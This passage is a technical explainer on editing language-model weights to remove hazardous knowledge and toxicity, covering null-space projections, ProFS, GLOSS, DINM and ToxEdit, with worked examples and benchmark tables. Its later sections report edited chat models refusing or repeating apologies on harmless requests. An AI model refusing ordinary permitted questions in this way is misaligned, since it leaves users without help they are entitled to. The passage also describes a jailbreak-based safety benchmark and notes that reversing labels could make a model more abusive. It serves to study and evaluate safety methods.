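$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_ik_i^\top=\frac1n KK^\top.$$

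4. Decompose this matrix into eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$.
5. Collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below the threshold $\gamma$ as the columns of $U_0$, and form the projector $P=U_0U_0^\top$.

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the retained activations. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_j=\frac1n\sum_i(u_j^\top k_i)^2$ is the average squared component of those activations along $u_j$. An ordinary covariance would be wrong here because it subtracts the average activation. If every benign activation had the value 5 in some entry, that entry would have zero variance, but changing the matching column of $W$ would still shift the output on all benign text.

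The size of $C$ depends on the length of an activation, not the number of tokens, so the editor can add up the products as the texts go through the model, without storing $K$. $C$ can still be large. In Zephyr-7B, an activation entering $W$ has 14,336 entries, so $C$ has about 206 million. For four layers of this model, Fang and colleagues needed under three minutes to collect the activations and almost ten to decompose the matrices. They also had to move the projectors back and forth between main memory and two 48 GB graphics cards. For UUE, Wang and colleagues use MLP outputs, which have only 4,096 entries in Zephyr-7B, so their matrices have about a twelfth as many entries.

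A threshold can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the eigenvalues. Fang and colleagues divide $KK^\top$ by the number of samples, as in step 3. Wang and colleagues define their threshold on $KK^\top$ itself, whose eigenvalues grow with every token added, so the same $\gamma$ becomes stricter as the retain set grows. UUE's default of 0.01 and the 0.002 that KUDA uses for Zephyr-7B are therefore not comparable. Ju and colleagues avoid the problem with an energy threshold. The editor protects the leading eigenvectors until their eigenvalues add up to a chosen fraction of the total, such as 99%, and frees the rest. Rescaling all activations by the same factor doesn't change which eigenvectors are protected.

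### A worked example

Suppose activations have three entries and $W$ has a single row, $w=(2,1,1)$, so that the layer outputs one number. The retained activations are the eight vectors $(\pm2,\pm0.7,\pm0.1)$, with every combination of signs. The signs make the cross terms cancel, and

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0.49&0\\0&0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are the three coordinate axes. A threshold between 0.49 and 4 frees the last two directions, and one between 0.01 and 0.49 frees only the last. Protecting the first direction covers 88.9% of the total energy, and protecting the first two covers 99.8%.

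A hazardous prompt produces the activation $k_f=(1,0.6,0.8)$, for which the layer outputs $2+0.6+0.8=3.4$. The editor wants this output to be 0. Of all the permitted updates that achieve this, the shortest is

$$d=-(w\cdot k_f)\,\frac{Pk_f}{\|Pk_f\|^2},\qquad \|d\|=\frac{|w\cdot k_f|}{\|Pk_f\|}.$$

With no constraint, $P$ is the identity matrix and the update points along $k_f$. The table gives the results for the three choices of free directions, including the effect on one retained activation and on a rephrased version of the hazardous prompt.

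| Free directions | Update $d$ | Length of $d$ | Output on $(1,0.6,0.8)$ | Output on retained $(2,0.7,0.1)$ | Output on rephrased $(1,0.6,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | – | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| All three | $(-1.7,-1.02,-1.36)$ | 2.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Last two | $(0,-2.04,-2.72)$ | 3.40 | 0 | 3.10 | 1.38 |
| Last only | $(0,0,-4.25)$ | 4.25 | 0 | 4.375 | 2.6 |

The unconstrained edit cuts the benign output from 4.8 to 0.55. Freeing only the last two directions leaves it at 3.10, and freeing only the last leaves it at 4.375, a loss of about 9%. The update gets longer as fewer directions are free, because it must produce the same change of 3.4 from a smaller part of the forget activation.

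The last column shows that this protection weakens the edit on a rephrased prompt. All three edits completely remove the output for the original prompt, so a test on that wording alone would rate them equal. But the rephrased prompt has no component in the last direction, so the strictest edit has no effect on it and the layer still outputs 2.6. Only the unconstrained edit, which did the most damage, comes close to removing the output for both wordings.

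### The bound on retained change and its converse

The same trade-off appears in the general case. A permitted update satisfies $D=DP$, so $Du_j=0$ for every protected direction, and only free directions contribute to the change in the retained outputs:

$$\frac1n\|DK\|_F^2=\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j<\gamma}\lambda_j\|Du_j\|^2\le\gamma\,\|D\|_F^2.$$

The root-mean-square change over the retained tokens is therefore at most $\sqrt\gamma\,\|D\|_F$. Wang and colleagues' bound has the same form without the division by $n$. In the example, $\gamma$ can be set to the largest free eigenvalue. For the strictest edit, the bound is $0.1\times4.25=0.425$, which equals the change in each retained output. For the middle edit, the bound is $0.7\times3.4=2.38$, while the actual root-mean-square change is 1.45. A single token's output can change by more than the root-mean-square change. Under the middle edit, for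 example, the output for $(2,0.7,0.1)$ changes by 1.70.

A lower threshold shrinks $\sqrt\gamma$ but usually lengthens the update, and the added length can outweigh the smaller $\sqrt\gamma$. If the forget activation were instead $(1,0.6,0.01)$, which has only a small component in the free direction, its output would be 2.61, and the strictest edit would need $d=(0,0,-261)$ to cancel it. That edit would shift every retained output by 26.1, whereas the unconstrained edit would shift the output on $(2,0.7,0.1)$ by only about 4.6. A strict projector can therefore do more harm than no projector when the edit must cancel the forget output completely.

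Wang and colleagues penalise the size of the update as well as projecting it. On TOFU, a stronger penalty preserved more of the retained answers but removed less of the forget set. With a weak penalty, the update damaged retained knowledge despite the projection. They attribute this to the retain set covering only part of what the model knows, so a large update can do harm along directions that the sample wrongly left unprotected.

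The bound also limits removal, because the edit can change the output on a forget activation by at most $\|D\|_F\|Pk_f\|$, which is zero for the rephrased prompt under the strictest edit. Ju and colleagues call the part of an input that lies in the free space its "null-space energy", and their argument that the model stays editable applies only to forget inputs where this energy is above zero. An editor can measure this energy before changing any weights. If it is near zero for most forget activations at the chosen layer, the editor has to raise the threshold or choose another layer.

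### General text or text close to the hazard

The choice of retain texts determines which directions are free. WikiText covers much ordinary language but little laboratory virology or exploit code. Directions that are active only in those subjects will have small eigenvalues, so the projector lets the edit change them. This makes removal easier, but it also lets the edit affect harmless work in the same field. In the example, the strictest edit would lower the output for a harmless virology text with activation $(1,0.6,0.5)$ that is not in the retain set from 3.1 to 0.975.

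Adding enough such text to the retain set would raise the third eigenvalue above the threshold and protect the harmless text, but it would also leave no direction in which to edit the hazardous prompt. Real models have thousands of directions, so protecting harmless text rarely blocks the edit entirely. Still, retain text close to the hazard will normally protect its own field and make removal less effective.

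For TOFU, Wang and colleagues combined text about the remaining invented authors with WikiText. For hazardous knowledge, they used WikiText alone, as Fang and colleagues did in their main experiments. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an advantage, since WikiText has so little to do with the forget set that removal and retention hardly conflict.

A harder test of KUDA replaced WikiText with benign text on subjects close to the hazardous ones. After retuning, KUDA removed about as much hazardous knowledge as before, but the model's MMLU score was two to three points lower. This is unsurprising, because the new retain set lacked the general text that had protected most of MMLU's subjects. The test gives little evidence on whether the closely related text protects ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security, which would need to be scored separately. It does suggest that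 such text should supplement general text and not replace it.

KUDA's threshold for making a model forget the Harry Potter novels fits the same pattern. Fang and colleagues used a fan wiki about the books as the retain set and needed a threshold of 0.08, forty times the value for Zephyr-7B on hazardous knowledge. Some of that difference may come from the model, since they used a different one for the novels. But a higher threshold would also be expected when the forget and retain texts share most of their subject matter.

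### Choosing the threshold

Wang and colleagues tested three values of the threshold $\gamma$ on TOFU, with Phi-1.5B and two authors to forget. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the ROUGE-L overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.332 to 0.315, but also lowered the overlap with the retained answers from 0.923 to 0.908 and a combined utility score from 0.521 to 0.504. The default of 0.01 removed almost as much as the highest threshold and retained almost as much as the lowest.

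The changes are in the expected directions but small. Two authors account for only 40 questions, so a difference of 0.017 in average overlap could easily be chance. The more reliable result is that UUE hardly depends on the threshold in this range. Perhaps few eigenvalues lie between 0.001 and 0.1, which would make the three projectors nearly identical. Counting the free directions at each threshold would show whether this is the case.

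The projection matters much more than its exact threshold. When Wang and colleagues replaced the projector with the identity matrix, general utility and the retained answers both got substantially worse. The edited model also matched a model retrained without the two authors less closely, so removing the constraint did not improve forgetting by that measure.

KUDA is far more sensitive to the threshold. To find the point at or below which removal starts to fail, Fang and colleagues set KUDA's forget loss to its most aggressive setting and lower the threshold step by step. At each step they compute a removal score that is 1 when accuracy on both hazardous biology and cybersecurity has dropped to the level of guessing, and close to 0 when either has barely moved. They call the first threshold at which this score falls below 0.9 the "stability boundary".

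For Zephyr-7B the boundary was 0.001, and Fang and colleagues set the threshold just above it, at 0.002. They then weakened the forget loss in steps until the model kept enough of its general ability. Tuning the two settings one after the other avoids a search over every combination. The final thresholds were 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.004 for Qwen3-8B, so a developer cannot copy the value from one model to another. They also found that identical settings could give different results on different graphics cards, although the trends stayed the same.

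The KUDA paper attributes the boundary to entanglement, because hazardous and benign texts share so many directions that a strict projector removes most of the forget update along with the harmful side effects. The toy example likewise has a boundary, at 0.01, below which no direction is free and no edit is possible. Below KUDA's boundary, changing the strength of the forget loss also had little effect on general ability, as expected if the projector was already removing most of the update.

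The cut-off of 0.9 is a convention, though. The search tunes the threshold on the same kind of removal score that later measures success, so a fair evaluation needs separate questions. The search also requires a removal score, which a developer may not have for a hazard that no benchmark covers.

### How much retain text is enough

If the retain set is small, some eigenvalues of $C$ are zero only because too few tokens were recorded. The rank of $C$ cannot exceed the number of recorded tokens, so with 5,000 tokens and 14,336 entries per activation, at least 9,336 eigenvalues are exactly zero. The projector allows edits along all those directions, even if benign text outside the sample produces activations along them. The retain set therefore needs varied text and many more tokens than an activation has entries.

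The tests suggest that this is not hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of WikiText passages in UUE's retain set step by step. Utility and the retained answers held up under moderate reductions and deteriorated only when few passages were left. Removal stayed almost the same throughout, which is a little unexpected because a smaller sample leaves more directions free. This suggests that UUE already had enough free directions to remove two authors with the full retain set.

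Fang and colleagues built projectors from random fractions of a larger collection of 61,000 samples. The eigenvalues were very similar at every fraction, and KUDA's results stayed close to the best after small adjustments to the threshold. Using a smaller fraction proportionally reduces the time needed to collect activations.

Both results concern the dominant directions, which a modest sample estimates well because they appear in nearly every text. But if the model knows a language that makes up one text in 100,000, the directions it uses for that language may have tiny eigenvalues even in a large, representative sample, because $\lambda_j$ is an average over all tokens. Random sampling would keep the same proportions, so a developer who wants to protect such a rare ability has to add texts for it.

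### Protecting the predictions instead of the activations

All the constraints so far keep a layer's outputs unchanged on benign text. This preserves the model's behaviour but is stricter than necessary, because some changes in a layer's output don't affect the words the model predicts. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., ICML 2026) allows such changes, which widens the range of possible edits.

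Null-space constrained edits are weight changes chosen to have little effect on the model's loss on a set of benign texts, $\mathcal L_{\text{cap}}$. Near the original weights $\theta_0$, the loss changes by a linear term plus a quadratic one. The quadratic term measures curvature, which is large in directions where a small weight change sharply raises the loss. Research on neural networks has repeatedly found high curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest, so an edit confined to the flat directions should do little harm.

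The linear term would vanish if training had reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Ikram and colleagues therefore replace the difference in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for a text $x$ and $\ell$ the loss against the correct continuation $y$, the divergence is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x),y)-\big\langle\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x),y),\,f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\rangle.$$

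For the standard loss of language models, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the edited model's next-token probabilities from the original ones. The constraint thus keeps the model's predictions where they were, whether or not they were right. Its average over the benign texts is approximately

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $G$ is a curvature matrix known as the Gauss–Newton Hessian.

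$G$ has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to store. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and splits its curvature into two small matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx C\otimes S.$$

$C$ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs, the same matrix as in the null-space methods. $S$ is the corresponding matrix for the gradients at the layer's output, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each output direction. The eigenvalues of the combined matrix are the products $\lambda^{\text{out}}_i\lambda^{\text{in}}_j$. Before every training step, CrispEdit rewrites the gradient in terms of the two sets of eigenvectors, sets the entries whose eigenvalue product is large to zero, and converts the result back.

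Suppose the matrix in the worked example had a second row whose output barely affects the model's predictions, so that $S$ has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. The products are 4, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first row, and 0.004, 0.00049 and 0.00001 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.02, CrispEdit may change the last weight of the first row and all three weights of the second, whereas a projector based on activations may change only the last weight in each row.

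Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every update in the exact null space of the activations also lies in the null space of $G$, since it leaves the predictions unchanged. In practice, both methods use a cut-off above zero, so the proof no longer applies. If benign text seldom uses a direction but the predictions are extremely sensitive to it, that direction could pass the activation test and fail CrispEdit's curvature test. The curvature method therefore isn't always more permissive, and in such cases being stricter is an advantage.

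Their cleanest experiment used LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for exact curvature calculations. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on pictures of clothing while projecting each update, and measured how well it still recognised digits. Projection based on exact curvature gave the best balance between the two tasks. Projections based on the Gauss–Newton matrix and K-FAC came close, and projection based on activations did clearly worse.

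The comparison is less clean on language models. Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B with several methods, using Wikipedia text as the benign set for CrispEdit. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, 80.5% of CrispEdit's edits succeeded, and the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. With AlphaEdit, 70.1% of edits succeeded and the GSM8K score fell to 45.5%. Adam-NSCL is the closest comparison to CrispEdit because it also projects gradients but uses only the activation covariance. With it, 16.6% of edits succeeded and the GSM8K score fell to 39.5%.

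These figures come from prompts in a question-and-answer format. Without that format, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded more often than CrispEdit's on the other two datasets (50.5% vs. 38.4% and 73.9% vs. 28.4%). The two methods also compute edits differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the subspace. There is strong evidence that CrispEdit does less damage, but its edits don't consistently succeed more often.

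CrispEdit also needs little tuning. A higher energy threshold protects more directions, but general abilities held up at every value from 0.5 to 0.99. They also held up with as few as 100 benign samples, whereas training without projection harmed them badly.

Most of this evidence comes from edits that add facts rather than remove knowledge. The ICML abstract of *CrispEdit* also covers safety unlearning tasks and reports an average capability loss below 1% across datasets. For hazardous knowledge, the extra room could help where the null space is too small, because it lets an edit act on directions that benign text also uses. However, the paper's lay summary describes models that learn to abstain from answering, which a model can do while its weights still contain the answer.

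### When several layers change

The bound covers one matrix and assumes that the activations reaching it are those the editor recorded. Once an earlier layer has changed, this is no longer quite true. Let $\delta$ be the small shift that earlier edits cause in a benign activation $k$. The output of the next edited matrix then changes by

$$(W+D)(k+\delta)-Wk=Dk+W\delta+D\delta.$$

The threshold limits only $Dk$. The original weights still pass on the earlier error as $W\delta$, and $D\delta$ can be large because $\delta$ may lie in the free directions, where $D$ acts most strongly. Later layers then transform the sum further. Ju and colleagues accordingly describe their protection as local and first-order. K-FAC has a similar limitation because it ignores interactions between layers.

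UUE and KUDA compute all their projectors on the unedited model and keep them fixed. A closed-form editor could instead edit the layers from lowest to highest, recording each layer's retain activations only after editing the layers below it. This would need no extra decompositions, and the threshold would again control $D\delta$, though not $W\delta$. A similar correction is harder during training because every step changes all the selected layers at once. In their LeNet experiment, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projector whenever the weights had moved by more than 25%.

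## Removing toxicity by projecting it out of the weights

The constraints described so far keep an edit away from directions that benign text uses. ProFS and GLOSS have no such constraint. They delete the toxic subspace from the MLP output weights, along with anything else those directions encode, so the damage depends on how accurately the subspace is estimated.

### What the projection deletes

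ProFS edits every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. In each one, it takes the toxic directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that it found from paired sentences, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and computes

$$P_{\text{toxic}}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_jv_j^\top,\qquad W'=(I-P_{\text{toxic}})W.$$

Each column $w_i$ of $W$ becomes $w_i-\sum_j(v_j^\top w_i)\,v_j$, which removes its component along the toxic directions $v_j$ and keeps the rest. Uppaal and colleagues deleted only two directions per layer from GPT-2 Medium, where each layer's output has 1,024 entries, and ten per layer from models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The edit took 16 seconds for GPT-2 on one graphics card, compared with 187 seconds for DPO. The edited matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model runs at the same speed.

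For a benign activation $k$, the output changes by $-P_{\text{toxic}}Wk$. If $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the retained activations, the average squared change is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|P_{\text{toxic}}Wk_i\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(P_{\text{toxic}}\,W C W^\top\right).$$

An editor could calculate this before changing any weights, but ProFS neither calculates nor limits it.

The projection also removes the layer's output along each direction regardless of sign. If one sign promotes insults and the opposite sign promotes courtesy, the edited layer can no longer use that direction to promote either.

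### Sparing the direction of frequent words

ProFS protects the direction of very frequent words, $\mu$, which it estimates as the average MLP output on the non-toxic sentences. Uppaal and colleagues found this to be the strongest direction in the uncentred differences between paired sentences, so a projection built from those differences would remove it first.

ProFS prevents this by removing $\mu$ from the matrix of differences $T^0$ before the singular value decomposition:

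$$T=T^0\left(I-\frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right).$$

Since $T\mu=0$, every direction the decomposition of $T$ gives is orthogonal to $\mu$. Therefore $P_{\text{toxic}}\mu=0$ and $\mu^\top W'=\mu^\top W$, so the edited matrix writes the same amount along $\mu$ as the original for any input.

Suppose an MLP output has two entries, the first for frequent words and the second for toxicity. A benign sentence gives $(10,0)$ and its toxic partner gives $(14,1)$, a difference of $(4,1)$. Deleting that direction turns both outputs into $(0.59,-2.35)$, so the benign output loses most of its frequent-word entry. Centring first removes the part of the difference that lies along the benign output, which leaves $(0,1)$. Deleting this direction instead gives $(10,0)$ and $(14,0)$.

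Centring had just as large an effect on GPT-2. With it, the toxicity score was 26.8% and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 32.5. Without it, the toxicity score fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so the lower score is not evidence of a better edit.

Centring protects only this one direction, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that the method is highly sensitive to which singular vectors it deletes. In GPT-2, the first two vectors after centring promoted swear words, while the third and fourth promoted ordinary words about news and politics.

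### ProFS as a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues argue that DPO's first training step on the same pairs already pushes the weights away from the toxic subspace, and that ProFS does the same with less noise.

They use a simplified model in which the probability of the next token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(w_y^\top Wx)$, where $x$ is an activation and $w_y$ the output embedding of the token. Let $(x_i^+,y_i^+)$ be the toxic half of pair $i$ and $(x_i^-,y_i^-)$ the non-toxic half. Up to a constant factor, a first DPO step away from toxicity changes $W$ by

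$$\Delta W\propto\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^\top-w_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^\top\right).$$

Each toxic activation contains the toxic component $Bf_i$, so the DPO step subtracts $w_{y_i^+}(Bf_i)^\top$. The step also contains terms for frequent words, shared context and noise. The shared context cancels in ProFS but not in DPO, because DPO multiplies it by a different token's embedding in each half of the pair. DPO has to average these extra terms out over many pairs, whereas ProFS uses a singular value decomposition to pick out the few directions that recur. This would explain why ProFS needs less data.

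The derivation does not quite lead to ProFS, however. The toxic component $Bf_i$ is on the input side of $W$, so the matching edit would be $W(I-P_B)$, where $P_B$ projects onto the toxic directions. This would remove the toxic component from the input. ProFS instead multiplies $W$ on the left, which removes toxic directions from the output.

An experiment on GPT-2 supports the connection more directly. Uppaal and colleagues calculated DPO's first gradient $G$ for each MLP output matrix and measured the share that lies in the toxic subspace, $\|P_{\text{toxic}}G\|_F/\|G\|_F$, with the projector on the left as in ProFS. For a random matrix with $d$ output entries, this share would be about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.04 for GPT-2. The share was substantially larger for the DPO gradients than for random matrices, and it was larger in later layers and grew with the number of pairs.

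They also compared ProFS with a fully trained DPO model. Both made toxic tokens less likely and frequent tokens more likely, and in both, the effects of separate layers nearly added up to the total effect. The weights can still differ despite this similar behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' study, DPO left the toxic value vectors in place, whereas ProFS deletes their toxic components. Comparing ProFS with a DPO step helps explain what the edit does at first order, but the two methods do not produce equivalent models.

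### ProFS compared with DPO

For their main tests, Uppaal and colleagues used pairs made by Lee and colleagues, who took non-toxic passages from Wikipedia text and generated toxic counterparts. Toxicity is the average classifier score on the difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, as a percentage. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium with different numbers of pairs:

| Pairs | DPO toxicity | ProFS toxicity | DPO perplexity | ProFS perplexity |
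|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 | 29.8 | 32.3 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO did with 1,000. Even with 2,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity only to 36.4. With 500 pairs, however, ProFS raised perplexity by about 9%, while DPO hardly changed it. Uppaal and colleagues chose the number of deleted directions by cross-validation but ran DPO with default settings, so a tuned DPO might have closed some of the gap.

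The starting layer matters too. The results in the table come from editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2. Deleting the supposedly toxic directions from layers 1 to 10 instead raised toxicity to 74.6% and perplexity to 38.4, both worse than in the unedited model.

ProFS has a clear advantage when some pairs carry the wrong labels. If $t_i$ is the centred difference for pair $i$, the toxic directions are the leading eigenvectors of

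$$T^\top T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_it_i^\top.$$

Swapping the labels of a pair replaces $t_i$ with $-t_i$, which leaves the product unchanged. The swap could still alter $\mu$, but the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction. With half of the 500 pairs mislabelled, ProFS's toxicity score rose only from 26.8% to 28.2%, while DPO's rose from 37.6% to 51.4%, above the original model's.

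This protection covers only swapped labels, so a pair whose sentences differ mainly in topic still adds a misleading direction. Because of the same algebra, ProFS never uses the labels to decide which end of a direction is toxic, so it would make the same edit if a developer reversed every label to make the model more abusive.

On larger models, Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO, and reported that ProFS reduced toxicity more in almost every case. They measured capability by average accuracy on seven tests of reading, common sense and school science. ProFS lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 63.2% on a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and raised it slightly on OPT 6.7B and GPT-J. The largest loss was on the base Mistral 7B. The paper gives averages of 64.2% before the edit, 65.3% after DPO and 63.6% after ProFS, but its scores on the individual tests average 64.6%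 for DPO and 63.2% for ProFS. Accuracy fell by three points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

ProFS can also remove directions that represent other kinds of unwanted answer. After ProFS edited Mistral 7B using 500 pairs from a general dataset of human preferences, GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Such win rates are weak evidence of safety. In one case, GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answer to a request for help with a phishing site, even though that answer included the words "you'll probably succeed, but you'll probably get caught".

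### GLOSS on recent models

GLOSS makes the same edit but deletes one shared subspace from all the layers it edits. Duan and colleagues compared GLOSS with ProFS and DPO on newer models, again with 500 pairs for the two projection methods and 2,000 for DPO. They added about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, whose longer contexts draw out more toxic text. Toxicity scores here run from 0 to 1.

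| Model | Measure | Original | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 |
| | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.614 | 0.376 | 0.388 | 0.134 |
| | Perplexity | 10.60 | 11.28 | 12.47 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.552 | 0.372 | 0.273 | 0.242 |
| | Perplexity | 9.67 | 9.92 | 10.75 | 10.14 |
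| Llama 3.1 8B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.643 | 0.293 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| | Perplexity | 9.71 | 10.71 | 11.59 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 |
| | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.459 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.215 |
| | Perplexity | 15.76 | 15.16 | 18.76 | 17.37 |

GLOSS had the lowest toxicity of the three methods on every model, and lower perplexity than ProFS. Its toxicity was much lower than ProFS's on Qwen3-8B, but only barely lower for RealToxicityPrompts on Gemma. ProFS beat DPO less consistently here than in the original tests, as DPO had lower toxicity in three of the eight comparisons. DPO also had the lowest perplexity on all four models, so the projections again achieved lower toxicity but somewhat worse language modelling.

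The other capability metrics in this comparison also measure text quality. Fluency falls when a model repeats itself, and consistency is the word overlap between the model's text on a subject and a Wikipedia article about it. Neither tests reasoning, so a loss like Mistral's on WinoGrande could go unnoticed.

GLOSS also seems to need more data than ProFS did on GPT-2. With 50 pairs, Qwen3-8B's score on RealToxicityPrompts fell only from 0.452 to 0.428. It took 500 pairs to reach 0.253. Keeping more directions in the subspace lowered toxicity further but increased perplexity, and so did including the early layers in the edit.

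Without the ranking by toxic vocabulary, GLOSS left more toxicity in every model and did more damage. When Duan and colleagues instead deleted a random subspace of the same size, toxicity barely changed, but perplexity rose more than with GLOSS. On Qwen3-8B, it reached 13.83, compared with 11.38 for GLOSS. This suggests that ordinary text depends less on the toxic directions than on typical ones, which is the property a null-space constraint would enforce. But the perplexity gap was much smaller on Gemma and Qwen3-14B.

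Self-Examination, which leaves the weights unchanged, did about as well as GLOSS. The model rates its own answer for harm and, if the rating is too high, tries again up to three times before refusing. On Qwen3-8B, the method scored 0.243 and 0.142 on the two sets of prompts, with almost no change in perplexity. It requires extra computation for every answer, and anyone who holds the weights can leave out the check, but it is a serious alternative for a company that serves the model itself.

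### DINM and the refusal of harmless requests

ProFS and GLOSS mostly edited base models, which continue a text rather than follow instructions. In chat models, however, an edit that makes the model refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones, which is the main form of over-editing in work on toxicity.

DINM, the single-layer editor that Wang and colleagues built, tunes $W$ with the loss

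$$\mathcal L=-c\,\log p_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W'}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_W(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

The first term, weighted by $c$, makes the safe reply $Y_{\text{safe}}$ to one adversarial prompt $X$ more likely. The second penalises changes in the model's predictions for one harmless question $q$. DINM also appends a short instruction to every prompt, telling the model to answer reasonable requests correctly. DINM does not restrict the direction of the update.

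Wang and colleagues tested DINM on SafeEdit, a benchmark they made by combining 540 harmful questions from nine categories with 48 jailbreak prompts. They used a classifier to label each reply as safe or unsafe. To see whether an edit generalises, they tested the edited model on the question without a jailbreak, on new questions, on new jailbreaks, and on new questions combined with new jailbreaks. The average share of safe replies rose from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama 2 7B Chat, and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral 7B. They describe the change as permanent, but these scores alone cannot establish that.

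Part of the gain came from the added instruction. When Wang and colleagues included the original attack in the average, Mistral scored 71.6% with the instruction alone, 80.3% with tuning alone, and 96.6% with both. The penalty on the harmless question had little effect, evidently because one question is too small a retain set to restrain an edit. Removing the penalty lowered Mistral's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 47.5% to 46.1%, and slightly raised Llama's.

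The unedited Mistral scored 51.2% on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop after editing to refusals. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. DINM also made models repeat themselves.

DPO and supervised fine-tuning damaged Mistral far more than DINM did. In a separate comparison on two kinds of attack, DPO made 93.7% of replies safe but reduced the TriviaQA score to 6.1%. Supervised fine-tuning made 87.5% of replies safe and reduced the score to 10.3%. DINM averaged 97.1% safe replies and a TriviaQA score of 42.9% over three runs. On Llama 2, which already had safety training, the TriviaQA scores of DINM and DPO were within two points of each other.

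### ToxEdit and the routing of harmful prompts

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Detoxification* that TriviaQA scores miss most of the damage DINM does. They extended SafeEdit with Defense Locality, a measure of how similar an edited model's replies to harmless instructions are to the original model's. They then compared DINM with their own method, ToxEdit.

ToxEdit avoids over-editing by leaving $W$ in place and editing a copy, $W^*$. A linear classifier reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and decides whether the prompt is harmful. At the chosen layer, the model then uses one of the two matrices:

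$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}Wk&\text{if the classifier finds the prompt safe,}\\W^*k&\text{if it finds the prompt harmful.}\end{cases}$$

Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. It worked best between layers 10 and 15, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to 1. They tuned the copy on a harmful prompt and a safe reply, as in DINM, but without the penalty for harmless questions. In the table, "safe replies" is the average over the four generalisation tests, and all scores run from 0 to 100.

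| Model | Measure | Original | DINM | ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Safe replies | 33.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| | Defense Locality | – | 3.9 | 95.4 |
| | TriviaQA | 64.8 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Safe replies | 43.5 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| | Defense Locality | – | 13.6 | 98.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 55.2 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Safe replies | 20.6 | 74.0 | 98.0 |
| | Defense Locality | – | 66.2 | 94.6 |
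| | TriviaQA | 59.2 | 59.6 | 59.4 |

DINM made 99.4% of Llama 3's replies safe and lowered its TriviaQA score by less than two points, but the edited model's replies to harmless instructions had almost nothing in common with the original model's. A developer who checked only safety and factual knowledge would have missed this problem. When a user asked for foods suitable for a sick girlfriend, the edited model apologised and then kept repeating the apology.

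Repetition and gibberish lower the similarity that Defense Locality measures, just as refusals do, so it can't be read as a refusal rate. DINM's fluency score on Llama 3 was 1.2, compared with 7.9 for the original model, so much of the damage was probably repetition. Lu and colleagues note that the safety classifier also counts meaningless strings as safe, so a broken model can do well on SafeEdit.

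The routing accounts for nearly all of ToxEdit's advantage. When Lu and colleagues sent every prompt through the edited copy, Defense Locality on Llama 3 fell from 95.4 to 6.7, about as low as with DINM. The edited matrix is therefore about as harmful to ordinary replies as DINM's edit, and ToxEdit preserves those replies by routing ordinary prompts around it.

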